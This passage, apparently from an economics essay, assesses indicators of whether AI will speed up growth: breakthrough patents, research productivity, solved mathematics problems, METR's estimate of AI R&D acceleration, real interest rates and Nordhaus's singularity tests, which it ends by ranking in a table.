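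The index is hard to use for AI because a patent filed in 2026 will not have ten years of later patents to compare it with until 2036. Kelly and colleagues found that versions using only one or five years of later patents also predict which patents later inventors will cite, so a provisional reading for 2025 should be possible soon. The clearest sign of faster change would be the index rising above its post-1985 level in many industries at once, since a rise limited to software would look more like the last wave.

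AI could also distort the index. If inventors in some fields start drafting patents with the same few models, the patents' wording will become more similar, even if the inventions don't. The yearly adjustment removes changes in language only if they affect all patents about equally.

### Research output per researcher

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth the economy gets from each researcher:

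*research productivity = TFP growth ÷ effective number of researchers*

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the pay of highly skilled workers. Since the 1930s, that number has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has slowed. Research productivity was therefore about 41 times as high in the 1930s as in recent years, and it has halved roughly every 13 years. The same pattern appears in individual industries. In the 2017 draft that Gordon cites, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density required 15 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s.

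The size of the fall in research productivity depends partly on measuring growth in percentages. If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon argues, growth has not really slowed since the 1930s. But sustaining that growth has taken about 23 times as much research, so most of the fall remains.

AI would have to raise research productivity by about 5 per cent every year just to stop it falling. If research productivity rose for a decade, that would break with the trend since the 1930s and be good evidence of faster growth to come.

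The measure would show such a break late because its formula includes TFP, which is noisy and slow to respond. AI also distorts the count of researchers. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars on computing for AI-run experiments would appear to have hired thousands of scientists. Measured research productivity could then fall while research was speeding up.

### What AI has done to the speed of research

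Tracking research itself gives more direct evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. At that rate, AI and mathematicians would resolve 64 in a year, 16 times the old record.

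The count starts in 1992, so it cannot be compared with the century of great inventions. It will also have to fall soon because only 68 of the problems are left, so a drop in 2027 would not mean that AI had got worse at mathematics.

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Sarma and colleagues call this kind of acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in AI capabilities. They suggest, for example, that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research.

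Few outsiders can check the figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sarma and colleagues had warned that competing laboratories might be reluctant to share such measurements. METR's estimate also covers tasks with clear goals, which are the easiest to improve on.

The gain is smaller in other sciences. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which leaves room for about 18 per cent more work in a 45-hour week. If all the extra time produced new results, it would make up for about three years of the decline in research productivity.

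But the time saved may not produce that much. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so the backlog may be the better indicator. If it shrank while scientists kept using AI every day, testing would be catching up with ideas.

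Mathematics is unusual because checking a result can be as quick as finding it. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, one counterexample disproves a conjecture, and the work requires no laboratory, patients or planning permission.

Medicine is slower at nearly every stage. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, and most of that time is spent on trials in people. If a drug takes 12 years, including three before the first human trial, AI that did the early work instantly would shorten the wait by only a quarter. A trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks also has to run until some of the patients have had heart attacks.

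AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. The early sign would be a higher success rate in trials, which would show up years before any gain in life expectancy.

In construction, AI can produce a better design for a block of flats in minutes, but the builder still has to buy land, get permission, pour concrete and find electricians. Each site is different, so lessons from one do not always carry over to the next.

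Gordon's informal indicator for this kind of work is a game he calls "find the robot". In 2018 he reported seeing none in the shops, restaurants, hotels, hospitals and building sites he passed, although robots had worked in factories since 1961. A player today could spot a driverless taxi in some cities. Forecasters would learn more about construction or nursing from a count of robots at work outside factories and warehouses than from solved mathematical problems.

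### Real interest rates

Investors also have a reason to forecast growth, and long-term interest rates reflect what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise sharply if markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who fear that AI will kill them have little reason to save either. In a standard model:

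*real interest rate = impatience + (γ × expected growth in consumption) + yearly risk of catastrophe*

Here γ (gamma) measures how fast extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, γ at 1 and no risk of catastrophe, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would add 5 percentage points. A high rate could therefore reflect expected fast growth or a risk of catastrophe, and the rate alone cannot show which.

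The US government first sold inflation-linked bonds in 1997, so there is no direct measure of real interest rates for 1870 to 1970. Economists have to estimate them by subtracting inflation from ordinary interest rates, and the results match growth poorly. Real rates were below zero for much of the 1940s, when the Federal Reserve was holding down bond yields, yet Gordon considers that decade the peak of TFP growth.

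The yield on thirty-year inflation-linked bonds rose from about 1.5 per cent at the start of 2023 to about 2.5 per cent in 2025. If γ is 1, this rise could mean that investors expect growth to be one percentage point faster for thirty years, which would be most of the gap between productivity growth before and after 1970. But heavy government borrowing and Federal Reserve bond sales also raise interest rates, so AI may explain little of the increase.

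It is easier to rule out that investors expect double-digit growth. If they were confident of it for most of the next thirty years, the yield would have to be several times as high. They could be wrong, as they were in early 2000, when the same kind of bond paid about 4 per cent but the computer boom had only four years left.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus proposed tests for a singularity, a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers and AI can replace other inputs. This would require the σ used to describe bottlenecks to be above 1, so that information takes a larger share of the economy as it gets cheaper. Several changes should then appear before growth explodes, and Nordhaus checked whether they had begun.

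Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising and information technology was a growing part of capital, as expected if a singularity were approaching. But both trends were so slow that he put any singularity about a century or more away.

His data end before generative AI. The table repeats the main tests with the latest figures.

| What should happen before a singularity | Recent figures | Result |
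|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps speeding up | Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026 | Unclear |
| Capital's share of income keeps rising | Labour's share fell to a record low of 54.1% in early 2026 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Capital grew at 3.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and output by 2.5% over the year | Weakly positive |
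| Information technology takes a growing share of spending | Computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, and investment in software and information equipment was still below its 2000 peak in 2023 | Negative up to 2023 |

These results are closer to a singularity than Nordhaus's. But one or two years of data cannot show that a trend will keep accelerating, and the fall in labour's share may be temporary. The data centre boom since 2023 has probably raised information technology's share of investment, although companies may cut that spending if the returns disappoint.

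The great inventions would have failed Nordhaus's tests. Productivity growth sped up once, around 1920, and then levelled off, while labour's share of income stayed fairly stable. AI could therefore match the great inventions without passing any of the tests except a single rise in productivity growth. The tests are useful for judging forecasts of 10 or 20 per cent growth, but much less useful for forecasts of 3 or 4 per cent.

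### Ranking the indicators

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. That makes sense here because the indicators that move early are mostly the furthest from daily life. The speed of AI development could double years before anyone's income rises, or the doubling could lead to very little. Life expectancy is much closer to what people care about, but it changes slowly.

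The table lists the indicators from those that should move earliest to those that should move latest. The order is a judgement based on how each measure works, since only a few have a record long enough to test it.

| Indicator | Reading in 1870–1970 | Latest reading | How early it moves | How closely it tracks living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI development (METR) | None | About twice the 2024–25 pace at Anthropic | Years before wide use | Very loosely |
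| Famous mathematical problems solved | No count before 1992 | 32 of the top 100 in six months | Years before any practical use | Hardly at all |
| Long-term real interest rate | No direct reading, but below zero for much of the 1940s | About 2.5% in 2025 | Up to decades ahead, if investors are right | Loosely |
| Scientists' backlog of untested ideas | None | Growing for 41%, shrinking for 25% | Years before new products | Loosely |
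| Breakthrough patents | Peaks in 1870–80 and 1920–35 | High since 1985, with AI-era patents not yet scored | Up to 40 years ahead, but takes up to ten years to measure | Moderately |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | None | 19% in June 2026 | Soon after firms adopt AI | Loosely, and a wider gap can mean harm |
| Nordhaus's tests | One rise in productivity growth, around 1920 | Mixed | Alongside productivity | Moderately |
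| Share of the economy transformed (DeLong) | About a fifth every thirty years, worldwide | No published count | Alongside productivity | Closely |
| Occupational turnover | Highest in 1940–70 | 2010–22 the highest since the 1970s | Alongside productivity or later | Moderately |
| Research output per researcher | Highest in the 1930s | Halving about every 13 years | After productivity, since TFP is part of the formula | Fairly closely |
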